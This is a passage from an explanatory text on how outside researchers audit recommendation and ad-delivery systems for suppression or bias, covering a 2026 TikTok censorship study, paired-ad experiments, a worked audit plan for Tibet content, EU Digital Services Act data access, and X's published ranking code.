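In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight academics (including Solomon Messing, the critic of the Facebook segregation study) tested the complaints. They tracked public videos from 1 to 29 January whose descriptions or metadata contained certain words. Some words matched the complaints: "ice" (the immigration agency), "alex pretti", and "renee good" (a woman whom an ICE agent had killed). Others were political ("trump", "epstein"), and two were nonpolitical ("recipe", "oscar"). The analysis covered more than 100,000 videos, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

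On 25 January, posts about the raids and the shootings fell almost to zero, and so did posts about recipes and the Oscars. Posting recovered about a day later, and views fell and began to rebound in the same way. TikTok blamed a data centre outage. A winter storm was cutting power across the mid-Atlantic and the South at the time, and three Oracle data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, were in its path.

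Anyone who counted videos about the raids on 25 January would have found hardly any, and could have taken this as proof of censorship. The academics' design avoids that mistake by making two comparisons at once:

relative change = (suspected topic after ÷ before) ÷ (comparison topic after ÷ before)

Suppose videos about the raids fall from 10,000 a day to 300, and recipe videos fall from 40,000 to 1,200. Both topics fall to 3 per cent of their earlier counts, so the relative change is 1 and there is no sign that the app singled out the raids. If recipe videos had stayed at 40,000, the relative change would have been 0.03.

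Comparing each topic with its own past removes the effect of anything that stays constant over the month, such as how many people post about it or how many of their videos the search terms miss. Comparing it with other topics removes the effect of anything that affects every topic on the same day, such as an outage. These comparisons don't rely on the auditor's guess about the right number of videos or on another platform's totals. The timing also counted against the users' theory, because a policy brought in by the new owners should have lasted longer than a day.

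The design still cannot account for a change that affects only one topic at the same time as the suspected suppression. A shooting makes people post more, so if posts about the raids had tripled while TikTok hid two-thirds of them, the trend would have looked flat. Users had also alleged that TikTok was suppressing two of the comparison words, "trump" and "epstein", so only "recipe" and "oscar" are real controls.

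The researchers listed other kinds of suppression they could have missed. TikTok might have hidden a small number of posts, or only the anti-Trump posts among those containing "ice", if these were rare enough or if other posts replaced them. If it had hidden one such video in 20, the total would have dropped by 5 per cent, which ordinary daily variation could easily hide. The researchers also could not see private messages, where users said the app was blocking the word "Epstein", or the contents of individual users' For You feeds. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight researchers, told NPR that outsiders could spot a massive change, such as the removal of all political content, but that subtle changes were "nearly impossible to detect" without more data. The study is therefore good evidence against a broad purge, but it provides little evidence about whether TikTok suppressed posts selectively.

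### Paired designs

The January study depended on knowing when the suspected change began. If a system may have been biased all along, an auditor can use a paired design, submitting at the same time two items that differ only in the suspected feature. This method is the closest to the résumé test, and researchers have developed it furthest for advertising.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought hundreds of Facebook ads for *Discrimination through optimization*. An advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, and Facebook's software then decides which members of the audience see the ad. The researchers ran an ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics at the same time, with the same budget and the same audience settings, which did not mention gender. Over 75 per cent of the people shown the bodybuilding ad were men, and over 90 per cent of those shown the cosmetics ad were women.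 Because the ads ran side by side, differences in who was online or in how much rival advertisers were bidding could not explain the gap.

The budgets had to be the same because budget was a confounder. When the researchers ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience ranged from over 55 per cent men for the smallest budget to under 45 per cent for the largest, probably because other advertisers compete harder to reach women. An auditor who compared a charity's small campaign with a company's large one could have mistaken this difference for an effect of the content.

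People's reactions were harder to rule out, since men may click on bodybuilding ads more often. Ali and colleagues therefore made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the image file still held the picture. They also ran ads with blank squares as a control. Among all US users, the audience was about 58 per cent men for the invisible male pictures and about 44 per cent men for the invisible female ones. Users could not see the pictures, so their reactions could not explain the gap, and Facebook's software must have classified the images and chosen the audience accordingly.

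Even this did not show that the skew was unjustified, because a platform could argue that it shows job ads to the people best qualified for them. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed this by pairing jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. For example, they advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, where more than half are women.

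Let *w* be the share of women among the qualified people who were online. Only the platform knows *w*. But if the software ignores gender, both ads should reach audiences in which the share of women is about *w*, so the auditor can compare the two shares with each other and never needs to know the baseline. If the shares are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the numbers of views are *n*₁ and *n*₂, and *s* is the share of women in both audiences combined, the test statistic is

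*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers ran three kinds of job ad on Facebook and LinkedIn, each with three audiences. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew in the direction of the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, only one comparison was significant, and only just. The researchers describe that skew as opposite to the direction they expected.

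The LinkedIn result shows what a null result can support. In one run, among views for which the researchers could infer gender, women accounted for 233 of the 474 views of the Domino's ad (49.2 per cent) and 232 of the 426 views of the Instacart ad (54.5 per cent). The difference is not significant (*z* is about −1.6). But a test of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least nine percentage points, so the run would probably have missed a skew of five points. The result is much stronger evidence against a skew as large as Facebook's than it is evidence that LinkedIn had none.

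Researchers have since used paired designs to test ways of reducing skew, as well as to detect it. Meta agreed in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice to reduce skew in housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the same ads run with and without the system Meta had built. The system brought the audience closer to the mix of eligible users, but advertisers paid more per person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people.

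The method works only if the auditor can create the items herself, and its results apply only to the pairs she submits. It also can't establish motive, because software that learns from past clicks can reproduce a skew that nobody intended. Randomly assigning people to feeds, as in the seven-week experiment on X, answers a broader question but costs far more.

### A procedure, applied to TikTok and Tibet

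The same principles can guide an audit of the accusation that TikTok hides posts about Tibet, which the hashtag report left unresolved. The auditor should settle every step except the last before collecting her main data.

1. Name the claim, the baseline and the frame. "TikTok hides Tibet" could refer to deletion, search results or the feed. She chooses this version: in the United States, the For You feed shows new videos criticising Chinese rule in Tibet to fewer people than it would if the videos were about another distant political cause. The baseline is how the feed treats two causes that matter little to Beijing, Western Sahara and Catalan independence. The frame is every public video posted in the United States during eight fixed weeks whose caption contains a term from her list. She compiles the list in English, Tibetan and Chinese with people who post about these causes, so that she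 doesn't miss the words they use.

2. Measure the supply. She counts the videos posted about each cause and their views. Suppose she finds 2,000 videos on Tibet with 4 million views and 3,000 on Western Sahara with 6 million. Each cause averages 2,000 views per video, so the lower total for Tibet comes from supply. She also records new videos within hours and checks them again after a week and a month, because a video that TikTok has deleted will be missing from a later count.

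3. Match the users. Tibetan activists may have fewer followers than Catalan ones, so she recruits 40 pairs of volunteers whose accounts are similar in size and audience. In each pair, a coin toss decides who posts a video about Tibet while the other posts one about Western Sahara. Both videos have the same length, tone and kind of footage. A week later the volunteers swap causes, so that a difference between the two accounts cancels out.

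4. Run negative controls and noise controls. Some pairs post about Western Sahara and Catalonia, and any gap between those two causes shows how much difference can arise without any Chinese interest. All pairs post the same videos on Instagram to check whether Tibet attracts fewer viewers there as well. To measure noise, both accounts in some pairs post near-identical versions of one video.

5. Fix the analysis. She chooses one main measure, the ratio of the two videos' views after 48 hours, and one main comparison, Tibet against Western Sahara. She decides in advance what to do about banned accounts. She deposits the plan with a time stamp but keeps it sealed until she has finished, since a company could read a public plan and adjust its system.

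6. State the smallest effect the design could detect. She takes the natural logarithm of each pair's ratio and measures its standard deviation, *s*, in the noise control. With *n* pairs, the smallest effect she has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is 2.8*s*/√*n*.

7. Publish the search terms, the videos and captions, the accounts' histories, the code and all the results, including runs that failed. For a chatbot, she would publish every prompt and answer.

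The sixth step may show that the audit is too small. Feeds are noisy, so suppose *s* is 1.5, which means that two accounts posting the same video commonly get view counts that differ by a factor of about four. With 40 pairs, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 1.5/√40, or about 0.66, which corresponds to a factor of 1.9. The audit could detect that TikTok was halving the views of Tibet videos but would probably miss a 20 per cent cut, which she would need about 355 pairs to detect.

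The table shows how she could interpret different results.

| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Tibet videos get half the views on TikTok and equal views on Instagram, viewers watch them for just as long, and the two control causes do equally well | TikTok's system treats Tibet videos differently |
| Tibet videos get half the views on both platforms | Viewers find the subject less interesting, or both platforms treat it alike |
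| Tibet videos get half the views on TikTok, and viewers there skip them sooner | The audience's taste, unless TikTok is showing the videos to the wrong people |
| Views are equal, but Tibet videos disappear more often within a month | Moderation, or creators deleting their own videos |
| No difference on any measure | No cut as large as a half; a smaller one remains possible |

Only the first row would support the claim, and even that would not show that anyone in Beijing or at TikTok intended the result. Comparing viewing time matters because a feed that promotes videos people watch longer will show an unpopular subject less often. This comparison is safer than the comparison of likes in the search study because the videos here were made alike and came from matched accounts.

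TikTok's change of ownership allows another test. ByteDance still owns the algorithm, but under the deal the algorithm will be retrained on Americans' data under Oracle's supervision. If Chinese influence had been reducing the reach of Tibet videos, their views might rise relative to those of the comparison causes after the retraining. A rise would suggest earlier suppression, but the audience may also have changed because some users left TikTok in protest. If relative views didn't rise, that would prove little while ByteDance's software stays in place.

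### What inside access adds

An outside audit can show that TikTok's system causes a gap, but usually not which part of the system does. TikTok could look up the score its model gave each Tibet video, any later adjustment to that score, and whether a moderator had intervened. These records would show whether the system had demoted a video in the narrow sense or only predicted that few people would watch it.

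In a 2023 paper on platform-supported audits, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann proposed a way to get part of this information without seeing the company's code. The auditor submits a test item and a list of users whose characteristics she knows. The platform returns the distribution of the relevance scores its model would give those users, with random noise added to protect individuals' data. Competition from other advertisers and differences in who is online don't affect the result, because the auditor tests the scoring model directly. For a test of bias in job ads, the researchers calculated that the noise would require a sample about four times as large. The proposal depends on a platform's cooperation, and it would miss anything that changes a post's visibility after scoring.

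European law could compel some of that cooperation. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from the largest platforms and search engines, those that about a tenth or more of the EU's population uses each month. One route covers public data. The other, Article 40(4), covers data the companies keep to themselves. Researchers using it must belong to a research institution, study the risks the Act lists and make their results available for free, according to a European Commission guide (2025). They apply to a national regulator, which then requests the data from the company.

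Most requests go through Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). In its survey of prospective applicants, 103 of the 116 who replied planned to apply within a year, and they expected to make about 600 requests, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria, the team reports in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Among other things, the regulator found that the researchers had not proved their status or shown in enough detail that they were independent of commercial interests.

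No one had obtained data through this route by mid-September 2026. Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, told a conference that regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Because the Act concerns risks in the EU, an auditor studying Tibet would also have to frame her request around something like effects on civic debate in Europe. Her findings might not apply in the United States, where the app now has different owners. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), so researchers could in principle request the records of real use that audits of chatbots have lacked.

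The Act also requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit each year. These auditors have internal access, but *Beyond the Checkbox*, which examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, found that they used methods from financial auditing to check whether controls existed at a particular moment. Those methods suit accounting ledgers better than recommenders that keep retraining. KPMG, TikTok's auditor, had to check whether users' settings changed their recommendations throughout the period, but admitted that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the system. EY said it had compared YouTube's outputs before and after a change of settings, but did not report how large the difference was. Companies whose auditors made unsupported claims tended to receive positive conclusions, while TikTok received negative ones where KPMG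 was frank about the limits of its audit. Ranking the platforms by these conclusions could therefore favor those with weaker audits.

Official checks can also depend on figures that the company supplies. The reviewer who monitors Meta's system for housing ads recalculates the skew from Meta's own totals, without access to internal data and without running test ads, according to the evaluation of that system. The newest European reports have a similar gap. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the app. Without that total, readers cannot judge from the figure how well the labelling works. But outside auditors do sometimes contradict their clients. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub as non-compliant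 on protecting minors for the second year running.

### Reading the code

X has gone further than its rivals by publishing much of its recommendation code, but auditors may still need to count outputs because the published code doesn't let them trace every decision to its source. Bekavac and Mayer tested how far an auditor can get with the version X released in September 2025. Because it runs to about 615,000 lines, they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. The trail led outside the release in 13 places, and they recorded each as a dead end.

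X's published code omits the parts that matter most for amplification. X scores a post by predicting how likely the reader is to like it, reply to it and so on, multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results. The release contains neither the main model that makes the predictions nor the weights X actually uses. All 30 published weights default to zero, which would give every post the same base score. The code also lets X's language model, Grok, label posts as spam or low quality, but the release does not define those labels. The code multiplies the score of a reply from someone the reader does not follow by 0.75 twice, leaving 56 per cent, but X can change those numbers without publishing anything.

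Published code can also mislead. The 2023 version of X's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. In the 2025 version, those boosts are either gone or in code that no longer runs. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings that only such leftover code refers to, and an auditor who did not check whether the code was still in use could have accused X of something it had stopped doing. An auditor could also wrongly clear X. One Grok label records a post's political leaning but, according to a comment in the code, does not affect recommendations. Nothing in the release contradicts this, but services outside the release could read the label.

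The code is most useful when combined with output tests. A count can suggest that subscribers' posts get more attention, and the code shows that the ranking model still takes subscriber status as an input, though not what effect it has. An auditor would then know to ask X to score the same posts with subscriber status switched on and off, which is a paired design run inside the company. X has a poor record on access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

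### Who should carry the burden of proof?

Someone who suspects a platform could reasonably object that these standards favour the companies. The auditor has to measure supply, users and noise, while the platform holds the data on all three and can refuse to share it. If only a flawless audit counts, a company can protect itself by making such audits impossible. Access has been getting worse. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter ended its free research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. TikTok removed the hashtag search soon after critics had used it.

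This objection is partly correct. Forty pairs of volunteers would probably miss a 20 per cent cut in the reach of Tibet videos, and a company that knew this could keep its suppression small enough to avoid detection. These studies are also expensive. Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on ads, and the job-ad study cost nearly $5,000 and took several months. But a weaker standard of proof would not help auditors detect small cuts in reach. It would lead them to accuse innocent and guilty companies alike, because both produce lopsided counts.

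A platform's refusal to share data is usually weak evidence of suppression. Suppose 95 per cent of companies that suppress a topic would refuse an auditor's request, and 90 per cent of those that don't would also refuse, to protect users' privacy or their own trade secrets. By Bayes' rule, a refusal multiplies the odds of suppression by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Withdrawing a tool just after someone has used it to criticise the company is stronger evidence. If 60 per cent of companies that suppress the topic and 30 per cent of those that don't would do that, the odds double. That is a reason to investigate, but far from enough on its own to settle the matter.

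An auditor who lacks the company's data can still make a smaller claim, such as "A search for Xinjiang on TikTok gives Polish teenagers almost nothing about the detention of Uyghurs." This claim needs a fair sample of searches and careful labelling, but no theory of the cause. It can justify a complaint or a demand for data, and European law requires large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, whether or not anyone intended them. A stronger accusation needs more proof, and the auditor needs the company's records mainly to explain why the results look as they do.

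An audit can also help fix a skew without identifying its cause. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a US state agency that used Google Search ads to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled as men. Comparing the counts with that target cannot show whether Google's software caused the gap or more men were searching for business advice. The agency split its budget between campaigns that used Google's gender labels, without excluding users whose gender Google had not inferred, and the skew fell. Corpus and Koenecke note that more rigorous audit designs are too costly for many advertisers to use on their real campaigns.

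Overstated accusations also harm the people who make them. The eight academics who studied TikTok argue in Good Authority that if the public will accuse a company of favouring the government whatever it does, the company loses little by doing so and might as well take the benefits. They call this the "Suspect's Dividend". It reverses the better-known "liar's dividend", in which the existence of fakes lets a guilty person dismiss real evidence.

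The argument assumes that people can't tell a well-founded accusation from a weak one. If they can, a company that starts suppressing content still risks damage from a good audit. The academics offer no data on how companies respond, and a false alarm might make a company more careful if it brings in regulators. There is better evidence for a simpler harm. The flaws in the hashtag report gave TikTok's chief executive a way to dismiss Senator Cruz's questions about it.
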